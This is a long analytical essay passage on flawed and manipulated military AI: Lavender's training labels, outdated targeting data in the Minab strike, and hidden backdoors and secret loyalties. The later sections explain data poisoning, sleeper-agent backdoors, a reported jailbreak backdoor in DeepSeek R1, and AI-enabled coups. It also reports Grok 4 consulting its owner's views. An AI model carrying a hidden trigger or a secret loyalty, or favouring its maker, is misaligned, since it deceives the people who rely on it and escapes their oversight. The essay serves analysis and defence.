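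According to these officers, Lavender gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets, most of them supposedly junior.

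Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, identifies Lavender's training method as positive-unlabelled learning in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), an interview about a legal and technical paper on Lavender. Developers using this method have a small set of confirmed cases, here known militants, and a large group of people whose status is unknown. The system scores the people in that group by their statistical similarity to the confirmed cases. The confirmed set has an unusually strong influence on the scores because there is no matching set of confirmed civilians to correct a mistake in it.

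One of Abraham's sources, who worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the confirmed set was wrong because the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The team included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, whom he didn't regard as militants. He said their phone and messaging habits were those of civilians, so training on them made the system more likely to mark other civilians with similar habits.

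The characteristics Lavender used are mostly unknown. A book by the officer who then commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. It suggests raising a person's score for being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often. One officer told Abraham that people in Gaza changed phones constantly during the war. If Lavender used signs like these, the bombing would have raised civilians' scores.

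### The 90% figure

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. The staff found Lavender 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and the army then approved its sweeping use.

Critics have usually taken this to mean that one target in ten was a mistake. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a Turkish state broadcaster's summary of later +972 reporting, puts the number of mistakes at about 3,700 out of 37,000 people. The true number could be much higher, because affiliation with Hamas is a wider category than membership of its military wing, and Abraham's article refers sometimes to one and sometimes to the other. Nobody has published the definition that the checkers used. If they counted civil defence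 workers as affiliated, they repeated the error in the training data, as the testers did with the relief lorries. If they approved 90 people out of 100, and 15 of those were police officers or rescue workers, only 75 of the 100 would have been fighters.

The sample also measured the system at only one setting. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days when targets ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He added that the army at times defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the machine then flagged civil defence staff and police. If the scores are at all informative, people with lower scores are less likely to be militants, so the 90% figure wouldn't have held for them.

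Better labels wouldn't have prevented all of Lavender's mistakes. According to B., most of them arose because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. A strike could therefore hit the wrong person even if the system had scored the phone's former owner correctly.

Human checks might have caught such cases, but the checks the officers described were minimal. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly to confirm that the voice on the phone was male. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior target. Another said that when attacks declined, he decided on his own to add about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets came home.

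### The army's denial and the evidence since

The Israeli army rejects this account. In a statement to the Guardian, it said that it uses no artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently.

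The first part of the denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. In footage that Abraham obtained, the lecturer describes a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranks the results and applies a threshold. He said the army had used it in 2021, and he stressed that people make the final decisions. The lecture supports the officers' account of how such a system works, but it can't show how the army used one after October 2023. Both accounts of verification could be true, since the army describes its written rules and the officers describe their daily practice. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army doesn't appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

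Later work has added more testimony and analysis than proof. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The defence think tank RUSI concluded in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the evidence suggested the army's systems were meant for speed rather than accuracy, but that nobody could fully judge the claims without access to them.

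In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA*, which Abraham directed with Rachel Szor, presented testimony from 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff. Some of them described AI systems that picked out large numbers of suspected low-ranking Hamas members, according to News' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026). The film builds on Abraham's earlier articles, so it isn't independent confirmation of them. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the filmmakers didn't independently verify the testimony or ask the army to respond before release. It adds that the witnesses mostly speak about different subjects, so no single claim is confirmed by all 24.

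Another objection is that most of the witnesses worked in intelligence and never saw the final decision to strike. *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion piece in the Jewish Chronicle, makes this argument but also reports the Guardian's reply that some witnesses took part in final authorisation. The objection matters less for the labelling of the training data, because an officer who approves strikes would know little about it. Someone on the data team would be a better witness, and the public record seems to contain one witness from that team.

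The army's own records may not show the error rate, because they may contain the same fault as the labels. TRT Haber's summary says the army recorded as a "terrorist" everyone killed after the algorithm had marked them. If that is right, a man marked by mistake would be counted as a correct target after his death, and checking the records later would not reveal the error.

### Policy, carelessness or concealment

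Much of what the officers describe was policy, and the people who carried it out knew about the 90% figure, the lower thresholds and the permitted number of civilian deaths. The officers said the army decided after 7 October to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a commentary for +972 Magazine, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that Israel's leaders wanted mass destruction from the start and that AI supplied the means. He cites a published account in which the army chief told the cabinet, about 48 hours into the war, that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. If the account is accurate, it helps explain the pressure that B. described, but it doesn't show that anyone widened the training labels to meet the demand.

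The labelling looks more careless than deliberate. The source from the data team complained of loose wording and didn't accuse anyone of wanting rescue workers killed. B., an officer, thought bombs were wasted on civil defence staff and police, which would be odd if the plan had been to mark them as targets. But if the team heard the source's complaint and carried on, it was no longer merely careless, and Abraham doesn't say whether the source raised his concern at the time or what answer he got.

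This would be manipulation only if someone concealed it from the people who relied on Lavender, so the army's public denials don't count. If someone told the officers who approved strikes that Lavender was "90% accurate" and let them believe this meant 90% fighters, while knowing that the confirmed set included civil defence workers, that person manipulated the system. No published evidence shows that this happened. According to the officers' testimony, Lavender was an internal policy of mass targeting built on careless labels. The labelling instructions and the briefing that came with the 90% figure could change that judgement.

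### Whether targeting is supposed to be biased

A military engineer might object that targeting systems are biased by design. A weapon that looks for enemy tanks is biased towards finding them, and a classifier with no bias towards military objects would be useless. On this view, every choice of examples, definitions, proxies and penalties is a deliberate bias, and calling some of them manipulation only expresses disapproval of the target.

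The reply works well for tanks, which are military by nature. A system that favours tanks favours lawful targets, and anyone who reads the specification knows what it will look for. The reply works much less well for people without uniforms. SIPRI's experts warned that a system becomes more vulnerable to bias the more its assessments depend on human behaviour. For example, a bias towards men who change phones often will pick out fighters only if fighters are the ones who do it, and somebody has to check that in the place where the force will use the system.

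The reply does not excuse the engineer who relabelled the relief lorries either. The force asked for a bias towards military vehicles, but she also biased the system towards lorries delivering flour, and the records still described only the bias the force had requested.

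## Keeping outdated data in use

The engineer had to relabel lorries to make the classifier report relief convoys as military. An official can sometimes get a similar result without falsifying anything, by continuing to use data that was accurate when it was collected but has become less accurate as the war has gone on. The official can always blame the failure to update it on a lack of time or money.

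### What goes out of date

Training data becomes outdated because a model keeps what it learned until somebody retrains it. If a team collected its images before a war, the model continues to classify vehicles based on peacetime traffic.

Many targeting systems also consult a database in which analysts have recorded what known sites are, such as barracks or radar stations. The system looks up these entries but doesn't learn from them. If a barracks became a clinic two years ago and nobody changed the entry, the system will still report a barracks, however good its image classifier is. An analyst who knows about the clinic can correct the entry in minutes, while retraining a model usually means collecting and labelling new images.

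It is easy to forget to update the test set, since no strike depends on it directly. An old test set measures how well the model would have performed under the conditions when its data was collected. If the training and test images both date from before the war, the model can pass the same test for years while its performance in the field gets worse.

### How a war causes data drift

SIPRI links data drift to how long a conflict lasts and how long the system has been running in it. In a long war, people flee and take their cars, a factory becomes a repair shop for tanks, and fighters who have lost their armoured vehicles start driving vans.

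A classifier can become unreliable even if it recognises vehicles as well as before. Suppose the army pulls out of the invented district and displaced families drive in. The district still has 10,000 vehicles, but only 100 are military. The model continues to flag 95% of military vehicles and 2% of civilian ones.

| | Before the army left | After the army left |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 3,000 | 100 |
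| Civilian vehicles | 7,000 | 9,900 |
| Correct flags | 2,850 | 95 |
| False flags | 140 | 198 |
| Precision | 95.3% | 32.4% |

precision = 95 ÷ (95 + 198) ≈ 32.4%

Two out of three flagged vehicles are now civilian. An officer who learned in training that the system is right 95% of the time can't tell this from the list of flags.

The scores mislead him too. Say that a score of 0.83 really did mean an 83% chance when 30% of the vehicles were military. That is odds of about 4.9 to 1. The ratio of military to civilian vehicles has since fallen from 3,000:7,000 to 100:9,900, a drop of about 42 times, and the odds for any particular vehicle fall by the same factor:

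4.9 ÷ 42 ≈ 0.12 to 1, or a chance of roughly 10%

This calculation assumes that the vehicles look the same as before. If the remaining fighters switch to vans and the classifier now flags only 40 of their 100 vehicles, precision falls further, to 40 ÷ 238, or about 17%. Retraining on pictures of the vans would help. When only the army's departure has changed the traffic, retraining isn't the obvious fix, because the classifier still recognizes the vehicles as well as before. In that case, the force needs to raise the threshold, recalculate the scores for the new mix of traffic, or stop using the system in that district.

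### How someone can use age deliberately

An official can refuse an update. Suppose a data team tells him that two-thirds of a targeting system's flags are now false and proposes a higher threshold for flagging. He wants a long target list, so he rejects the proposal, saying he needs the team for other work, and he doesn't pass the warning on to the officers who use the system.

Choosing an old snapshot takes slightly more effort. Suppose a database listed 500 buildings as military in 2020, and reviewers in 2026 found that 60 of them had become homes, clinics or schools. A planner under orders to produce 500 targets could load the 2020 version. Every entry was true when an analyst wrote it, so a search for forged entries would find nothing. If the planner also removed the dates, users of the list could not see how old it was.

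Someone can also certify a system on an old test. The classifier scores 95.3% every time testers run it on images from the start of the war, when 3,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were military. The certificate has this year's date, so officers who read it will probably assume the images are recent too.

A force isn't manipulating anyone when it openly keeps using an old model because the new one performs badly at night, or an old site list because it has no other.

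### Telling intent from neglect

Large databases always contain some old entries, so the age of an entry is weak evidence that someone deliberately kept it in use. Investigators would do better to start with any warnings that the data was outdated. They would need to find out who received each warning, whether that person read it, and whether it described the risk to civilians or only mentioned a "data quality issue".

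Declining an update is stronger evidence of manipulation if the reason given was false. An official who cited a lack of money but paid for three other updates that month should be asked to explain. Missing dates are even more suspicious, because people who neglect a database don't usually delete a column from it. But a clumsy transfer to new software can also lose the dates, so investigators should check whether other fields disappeared at the same time.

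They could also compare the updates that staff made with the ones staff left out. Say that in one year staff received 200 reports of new military sites and entered 180 of them, but received 50 reports that a listed site had become civilian and entered only 5. Plain neglect ought to affect both kinds of report. Busy staff might innocently have dealt with threats first, so the figures would justify asking questions but wouldn't prove that anyone wanted the clinics left on the list.

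### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that they killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Iranian Red Crescent gave a total of 175, which Reuters couldn't confirm.

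The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. By 2018 the walls were brightly painted and the school had a football pitch. A Reuters investigation published by TimesLIVE as *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026) found that the school also had a website full of photographs of its pupils and appeared in a local business listing.

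The US has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most of what is known about the inquiry comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. They said that US records still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database that informs targeting. Before the war, staff entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

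The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times finding that the targeting officials used satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. But the painted walls were already visible from space in 2019, seven years before the strike. The imagery may have been older than reported, or it may have shown the building without anyone recognising it as a school.

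### What part AI played

No published account describes a machine-learning model classifying the school as military. The wrong classification was already in the records. According to the officials, AI mattered in two other ways. Staff could use Maven to do much of the work on target lists in several minutes instead of hours, and some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, relied on it too heavily. Those staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this.

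Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said users often come to expect such tools to do things the contracts don't require. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for errors and contradictions. The addition suggests that Maven didn't reliably do this check before, but it doesn't show that Palantir had led anyone to expect the check.

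The officials also blamed haste and staff cuts. The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school, partly because planners had decided not to involve them. These reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory, and the officials couldn't say whether one would have caught the mistake.

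### What remains disputed about Minab

A UN fact-finding mission reported on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the US strike was a war crime. The mission found no sign of military use of the school and concluded that the failure to update and verify the intelligence was worse than negligence, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It said the US acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The Los Angeles Times reported that the Defense Department declined to comment on the mission's report.

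The mission also said the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described an old classification that nobody had corrected. Both could be true. But a report of a commander's whereabouts is presumably recent, and if it was the main reason for the strike, old data explains less of what happened than most accounts suggest.

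President Trump at first claimed that Iran was responsible. In June he said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose, and in July he said that it might never be possible to say what happened. Hegseth has said that the United States wouldn't deliberately target civilians.

Nothing published so far shows that anyone kept the entry out of date on purpose. The analyst's 2019 note was a kind of warning, but no one has reported that it reached a person who could correct the targeting database and chose not to, or that anyone refused an update or deleted a date. The UN mission's finding of recklessness is about the decision to strike, and its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is lower than a criminal court's. On this evidence, Minab is a case of neglect, perhaps criminal neglect, rather than manipulation.

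The Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike could change that. Officials said it had been nearly complete for months, but advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. As of 22 November, the government had still not stated the cause, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Atlantic.

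### The embassy in Belgrade

A force can make this kind of mistake without machine learning. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away.

George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that his officers had used an unsuitable method to work out the building's position from its street address. The databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. Some US officials knew where the new embassy was, but nobody had asked them to check the target. One intelligence officer doubted that the target was the right building and raised his concerns by phone, but the strike went ahead.

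China never accepted that this was an accident. Later in 1999 the Observer and the Danish newspaper Politiken, citing unnamed sources, reported that the US had bombed the embassy on purpose because it was relaying Yugoslav military signals. The US and British governments denied it. Outdated maps were a believable explanation, but China had no way to check it from outside.

In both Belgrade and Minab, somebody in the US government had the right information, but it never reached the target list, so it is hard to argue that AI was necessary for the Minab strike. Maven may still have made such an error more likely by letting planners get through so many targets that people spent less time on each.

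### Remedies and what they cost in wartime

Putting dates on records is the easiest remedy. Each entry needs the date of the latest image it relies on and the date when a person last confirmed what the site was used for. The date of the last edit isn't enough, because an analyst who fixed a spelling mistake would make a ten-year-old judgement look new. Entering the dates takes seconds, but in wartime tired staff may type today's date without checking anything, and somebody has to research the older records that have no dates.

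If the data on each site has an expiry date, the software stops offering the site as a target after that date until an analyst has checked it again. Data on a runway might stay valid for years, and data on a house that fighters use as a command post for less than a day. Suppose a force lists 10,000 fixed sites and each check takes two hours. Checking every site once a year takes 20,000 hours, or about 12 full-time analysts, and checking four times a year takes about 47. If the force is behind on its checks when a war starts, the software may block a real missile base as a target, so commanders would need a way to override the block, with a record of who used it and why. A yearly expiry date would have made somebody look at the Minab site several times after 2018, though it couldn't guarantee that they would recognise a school.

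Drift monitoring means comparing what a system receives and reports now with what it received and reported when the force tested it. In the invented district, the classifier used to flag 29.9% of all vehicles, and after the army left it flagged 2.9%. Staff can see that drop without knowing which flags are correct. If the error rates haven't changed, they can also work out the new share of military vehicles, p:

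0.95p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.0293, so p = 0.01

They could then check 100 flags by hand and would find that only about 32 were correct. This kind of monitoring won't reveal an outdated entry in a site database, so the database needs its own checks.

Drift monitoring would set off many alarms in wartime, because almost everything changes from week to week. It also needs data from the front, sent over links the enemy may be jamming, and it takes analysts away from looking for new threats to check old flags. The alarms should go to someone with the authority to suspend the system, other than the official who wants a long target list. Each alarm leaves a dated warning on file, which makes it harder for an official to claim later that he didn't know.

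A mandatory recheck requires a person to compare each target with recent information shortly before the strike. At half an hour each, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. The crew of a mobile missile launcher may be able to fire and drive away within half an hour, so a force might reasonably accept a shorter check for that kind of target. A shorter check is much harder to justify for buildings. Mark Cancian, a retired US Marine officer quoted by TimesLIVE, said Central Command would have had a longstanding list of targets in Iran, and that the lesson was to review such lists periodically and more closely. Planners could have done much of that work before the war, and the law already requires them to do everything feasible to verify a target.

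Palantir's new feature might make rechecks easier, and a person familiar with it told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. But the software can only compare records it has access to. It would have missed the analyst's note from 2019 unless somebody had first connected the two systems. Staff who assume it catches everything would repeat the mistake some of them made with Maven before the strike.

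## Hidden triggers and secret loyalties

The engineer's false labels make the classifier misreport relief lorries every day, and an outdated site list is wrong every day too. Anyone who checks enough results against the facts will find either fault. But someone can also build in a fault that appears only in certain circumstances, so that the system works properly for months, including throughout its tests, and then fails on the first day of an offensive.

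### From a constant slant to a secret loyalty

The simplest hidden aim is a constant slant, such as a language model that summarises intelligence and always describes one country's army as slightly weaker than the reports suggest. Banerjee and Aarne, who write mainly about political slant, consider it the least worrying way to subvert a model, because evaluators can find it by asking enough questions on the subject. Removing it is harder, since developers can't easily trace a slant to particular items in trillions of words of training text. People also disagree about what counts as a neutral answer to a political question, though this is less of a problem with estimates of tank numbers, which analysts can compare with later evidence.

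A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical drone that works normally until it recognises a certain visual marker on the battlefield, then malfunctions or fails to engage. Suppose a state buys such drones, and somebody at the supplier has arranged for them to ignore any vehicle that carries one side's marking. The drones perform well in trials and in the first months of the war, but when the enemy paints the marking on its tanks and attacks, the drones ignore the tanks.

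The most complex hidden aim is a secret loyalty, which someone deliberately builds in so that the model serves a particular actor. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) calls this actor the principal, and its examples include a hostile state and an executive at an AI company. A drone with a fully developed loyalty wouldn't need a marking, because it would work out for itself which vehicles belonged to its principal and whether sparing them would help.

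An attacker who plants a backdoor has to choose both the trigger and the resulting behavior in advance, while one who gives the system a secret loyalty only has to choose whom it serves.

### When it activates and what it can do

According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by the research institute Forethought, the agenda by Kwon and colleagues classifies secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth ranges from a single narrow trigger to the model's continuous judgment of whether the moment is right. Action breadth ranges from a single predetermined action to whatever the model judges will help its principal. Pairing either end of one range with either end of the other gives four ways the drone could be built.

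| | Action fixed in advance | Model chooses its actions |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger sets it off | It ignores any vehicle with the marking | After a coded signal, it does whatever it judges will help the principal |
| Model judges when to act | It holds fire whenever it judges that the principal's troops are in danger | It looks for ways to help the principal on every mission |

An image classifier can contain a backdoor, but it can't have a broad loyalty because it doesn't plan or act. A language model that drafts strike plans or operates other software could come much closer to having one. A force that uses both kinds of system has reason to worry about backdoors in either, and about broad loyalties mainly in planning and staff work.

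A backdoor with a trigger also has a practical weakness for the attacker, because the other side can discover the trigger and copy it. If the trigger is a painted pattern, the attacker has to paint it on their tanks, and enemy soldiers may notice that their own drones never hit the painted ones. They can then paint their own vehicles too. A secret loyalty doesn't depend on a signal that others could copy, but the principal has to trust the model's judgement about when to act, and a misjudgement could expose him.

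### What the marking does to the figures

In the invented district, with 3,000 military and 7,000 civilian vehicles, the classifier flags 2,850 military vehicles and 140 civilian ones. Suppose it has a backdoor and the enemy paints the trigger marking on 600 of its military vehicles. The classifier flags none of those but still flags 95% of the other 2,400.

correct flags = 0.95 × 2,400 = 2,280

precision = 2,280 ÷ (2,280 + 140) ≈ 94.2%

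Precision was 95.3% before, so an officer who checks a sample of the flags would hardly see a difference. But the classifier now finds 76% of military vehicles, down from 95%, and the 600 it misses may be the ones leading the attack.

An officer can check a false report, but a vehicle that the system ignores never appears on his screen. He would learn about it only from another source, such as a patrol or a second system from a different supplier. Tests before deployment wouldn't reveal the problem unless some of the test vehicles happened to carry the marking.

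### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a simple backdoor needs surprisingly little poisoned data. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text, then had the models continue ordinary passages with and without a trigger.

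Models with 100 poisoned documents in their training data didn't learn the backdoor. With 250, models of every size learned it, producing gibberish when the trigger was present but continuing ordinary passages normally.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The largest model learned from about 260 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text, so 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the size used in the experiment. In fact the same 250 documents were enough for the largest model as for the smallest:

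250 × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

The same pattern held for a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. It also held in fine-tuning, the smaller round of training that comes later, for a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In those experiments, the number of poisoned examples still mattered most when the researchers raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

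To produce gibberish in response to a trigger, a model only has to learn one link between a signal and a response, and it needs no information about who benefits. A loyal model would have to identify its principal's interests in situations its training never covered, and choose actions that served them. Language models already contain a great deal of information about heads of state and what they want, but training would still need to add a lasting disposition to act on it. How much data that takes is an open question.

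The experiment has limits even as evidence about backdoors. Leading commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack. They didn't test whether the backdoors they planted in early training would survive the later training that turns a model into a usable assistant, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The study didn't examine how many images it would take to plant a backdoor in a vehicle classifier.

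Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting any chosen document into the training set, rather than the number of documents. This is reassuring about outsiders, but much less so about a contractor who prepares an armed force's training data, because he already has access to it.

### Sleeper Agents and what followed

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions, is an influential early study of whether standard safety training can remove backdoors from language models. The researchers deliberately trained one set of models to write sound code in most circumstances but insert security flaws when a particular cue was present. Safety training largely failed to remove this behaviour. When the researchers trained models on examples that provoked the behaviour, some learned to recognise their trigger more precisely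 instead of dropping the behaviour.

Souly and colleagues note that Hubinger's team found backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but that the team didn't plant them during the first, public round of training. The team had full control of its models, as a supplier or a well-placed insider would. Its experiment therefore shows that a backdoor can survive an honest attempt to make a model safe, but not that an outsider could plant one. Here again, the researchers specified the hidden behaviour, and the model had no principal to serve.

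Kwon and colleagues have since reported that it is already possible to train simple secret loyalties into models with public weights, and that an auditor who only questions the model can miss them. The loyalties demonstrated so far are narrow, so they belong near the top left corner of the table.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. According to the company, the model could identify xAI as its maker, so it searched for what xAI or Musk thought.

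Kwon and colleagues mention the case as a sign that deployed systems can behave this way. It isn't a secret loyalty, because no evidence shows that anyone built the behaviour in on purpose. It also wasn't well hidden, since users could see the searches among the steps Grok displayed.

xAI's explanation is plausible, but it isn't entirely comforting. If it is right, a model can begin to favour its maker's owner without anyone intending it, merely from what it has learned about its own origins. Grok is now one of the models on GenAI.mil. Suppose a staff officer asks it to compare satellite companies, one of which Musk also runs. A tilt towards that company would affect the decision in the same way whether somebody had planted it or not. Nobody has reported that Grok does this, but a buyer could test for it by asking the same question about companies with different owners.

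### Whether current models could carry out a sophisticated loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish basic backdoors, which they consider already technically feasible, from sophisticated loyalties, in which a model schemes for its principal across many situations without a trigger. They judge that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for that kind of scheming, but expect that this could change in the near future.

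*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) gives three conditions that would all have to hold before a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe. The principal must be able to train the intended loyalty into the model, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must be capable enough, and deployed in the right places, to do serious damage.

He thinks models already meet the first condition or soon will. The main doubt is that training can have broader effects than intended. In one well-known experiment, models trained only to write insecure code became hostile in general, praising violence and saying that AIs should enslave people. A model trained to favour one dictator might likewise learn to favour dictators in general, which would reveal the planted loyalty. But Banerjee cites two experiments in which such loyalties stayed as narrow as intended.

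Banerjee is least certain about concealment. A human spy can think in private and leave notes for a contact, while a company can monitor a model's written reasoning and deny it any private channel. He expects the company's advantage to shrink as models improve. Among capabilities, he worries most about AI's ability to train its own successors, because a model could pass a loyalty on to them. He thinks control of robots and other physical systems, which matters most for weapons, is further off.

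Banerjee's essay and his paper with Aarne don't really conflict, because being able to train a loyalty into a model is different from the model being able to pursue it for months undetected. But they aren't independent assessments, since he wrote or co-wrote both. He also co-wrote the agenda by Kwon and colleagues.

### Whether it has happened in a weapon

Banerjee and Aarne's drone example is hypothetical, but they also describe an attack on a chatbot that they say has already happened. They say that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator used public code to plant a backdoor in DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, so that users could bypass its safeguards. Their source is an article that Pliny himself co-wrote. None of their examples is a confirmed backdoor or secret loyalty in a fielded weapon.

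The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that there are none. A force that found a backdoor in its drones would have good reason not to tell the enemy, and a drone with a backdoor that nobody has triggered appears to work normally.

States have done something similar with older technology. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments around the world. The two agencies rigged many of the machines so that they could read the customers' messages. The full story became public only in 2020.

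Crypto AG shows that states have the motive and patience to compromise equipment that armed forces can then rely on for decades. It doesn't show that they could do the same with a loyalty trained into a model. Experts designed the mathematical weakness in the machines and could check it, but nobody can yet specify a model's dispositions that precisely.

### The argument about coups

The most serious worry is that someone could use disloyal military systems against their own country's government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that anyone who wants to seize power by force needs soldiers, who may refuse. In a mature democracy they almost certainly would, and each would expect the others to refuse too. If machines fully replaced soldiers, this check would disappear unless someone built an equivalent one into the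 machines.

Systems that are openly loyal to a single leader could remove the check. Forethought imagines a country rushing to buy robot soldiers during a tense period. The head of state is formally the commander-in-chief, so he can argue that the robots should obey him. The designers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody settles which should prevail when the two conflict. Years later he gives an illegal order, and the robots carry it out.

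This can happen without anyone hiding anything. If the officials and officers who rely on the robots know that the leader's orders come first, the design may be dangerous, but it isn't manipulation. It becomes manipulation if someone tells them that the robots will refuse unlawful orders, knowing that the robots won't.

The other way is through systems that are secretly loyal to someone, who may be outside the chain of command. Forethought considers the head of an AI company the most likely culprit. If AI systems did most of the company's research, he could order them to make the next generation loyal to him without any employee knowing. Each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, until one ended up in weapons the army buys. By then, the army's inspectors would be looking for something that had entered the company's systems years before the contract.

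### Why a small force might be enough

Forethought says a few battalions have been enough for some past coups, where the plotters could prevent other forces from intervening. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains this with a theory from political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight their own countrymen and, above all, don't want to be on the losing side, so they do what they expect other soldiers to do. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that the generals support them, to make everyone believe the coup has already succeeded. If nobody contradicts the announcement, soldiers start to side with the plotters because they expect others to do the same.

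On this theory, most of the army can prefer the old government and still do nothing, because no unit knows what the others think. Davidson applies this to machines, arguing that 10% of them being secretly loyal to a plotter would be enough for the plotter to seize power if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

Such a coup would also be fragile. If 100 of an army's 1,000 equally strong units were loyal to the plotter, they would be outnumbered once more than 100 of the other 900, or about one in nine, intervened against them. The plotter would therefore need almost all the other units to stay out, so how they would respond matters at least as much as how many units he controls.

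### How much autonomy the argument needs

Forethought's argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers. This is its most demanding assumption, and Forethought acknowledges that such technology is far beyond what existed in 2025. It also says the argument doesn't rest on strong assumptions about how many companies lead the field, whether the country is a democracy, or whether AI alignment succeeds.

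Military AI in 2026 still depends heavily on people. Maven recommends targets for people to approve, and drones need crews to arm, refuel and repair them. A plotter who controlled the drones but not the crews might have a few hours before the batteries ran out. By Singh's account, a few hours could be enough, as long as the crews then believed he had won. But he would still have to persuade people, which the machines were supposed to make unnecessary.

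A coup leader would also have to govern afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with it. Davidson thinks very capable AI could replace the people who refused to cooperate, but that requires automation well beyond the army. The argument is therefore much weaker for a force that uses AI to help its soldiers than for one that has replaced them. A country could monitor the danger by checking how many people would have to cooperate before each armed system could be used at home.

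### Rival forces and the problem of inaction

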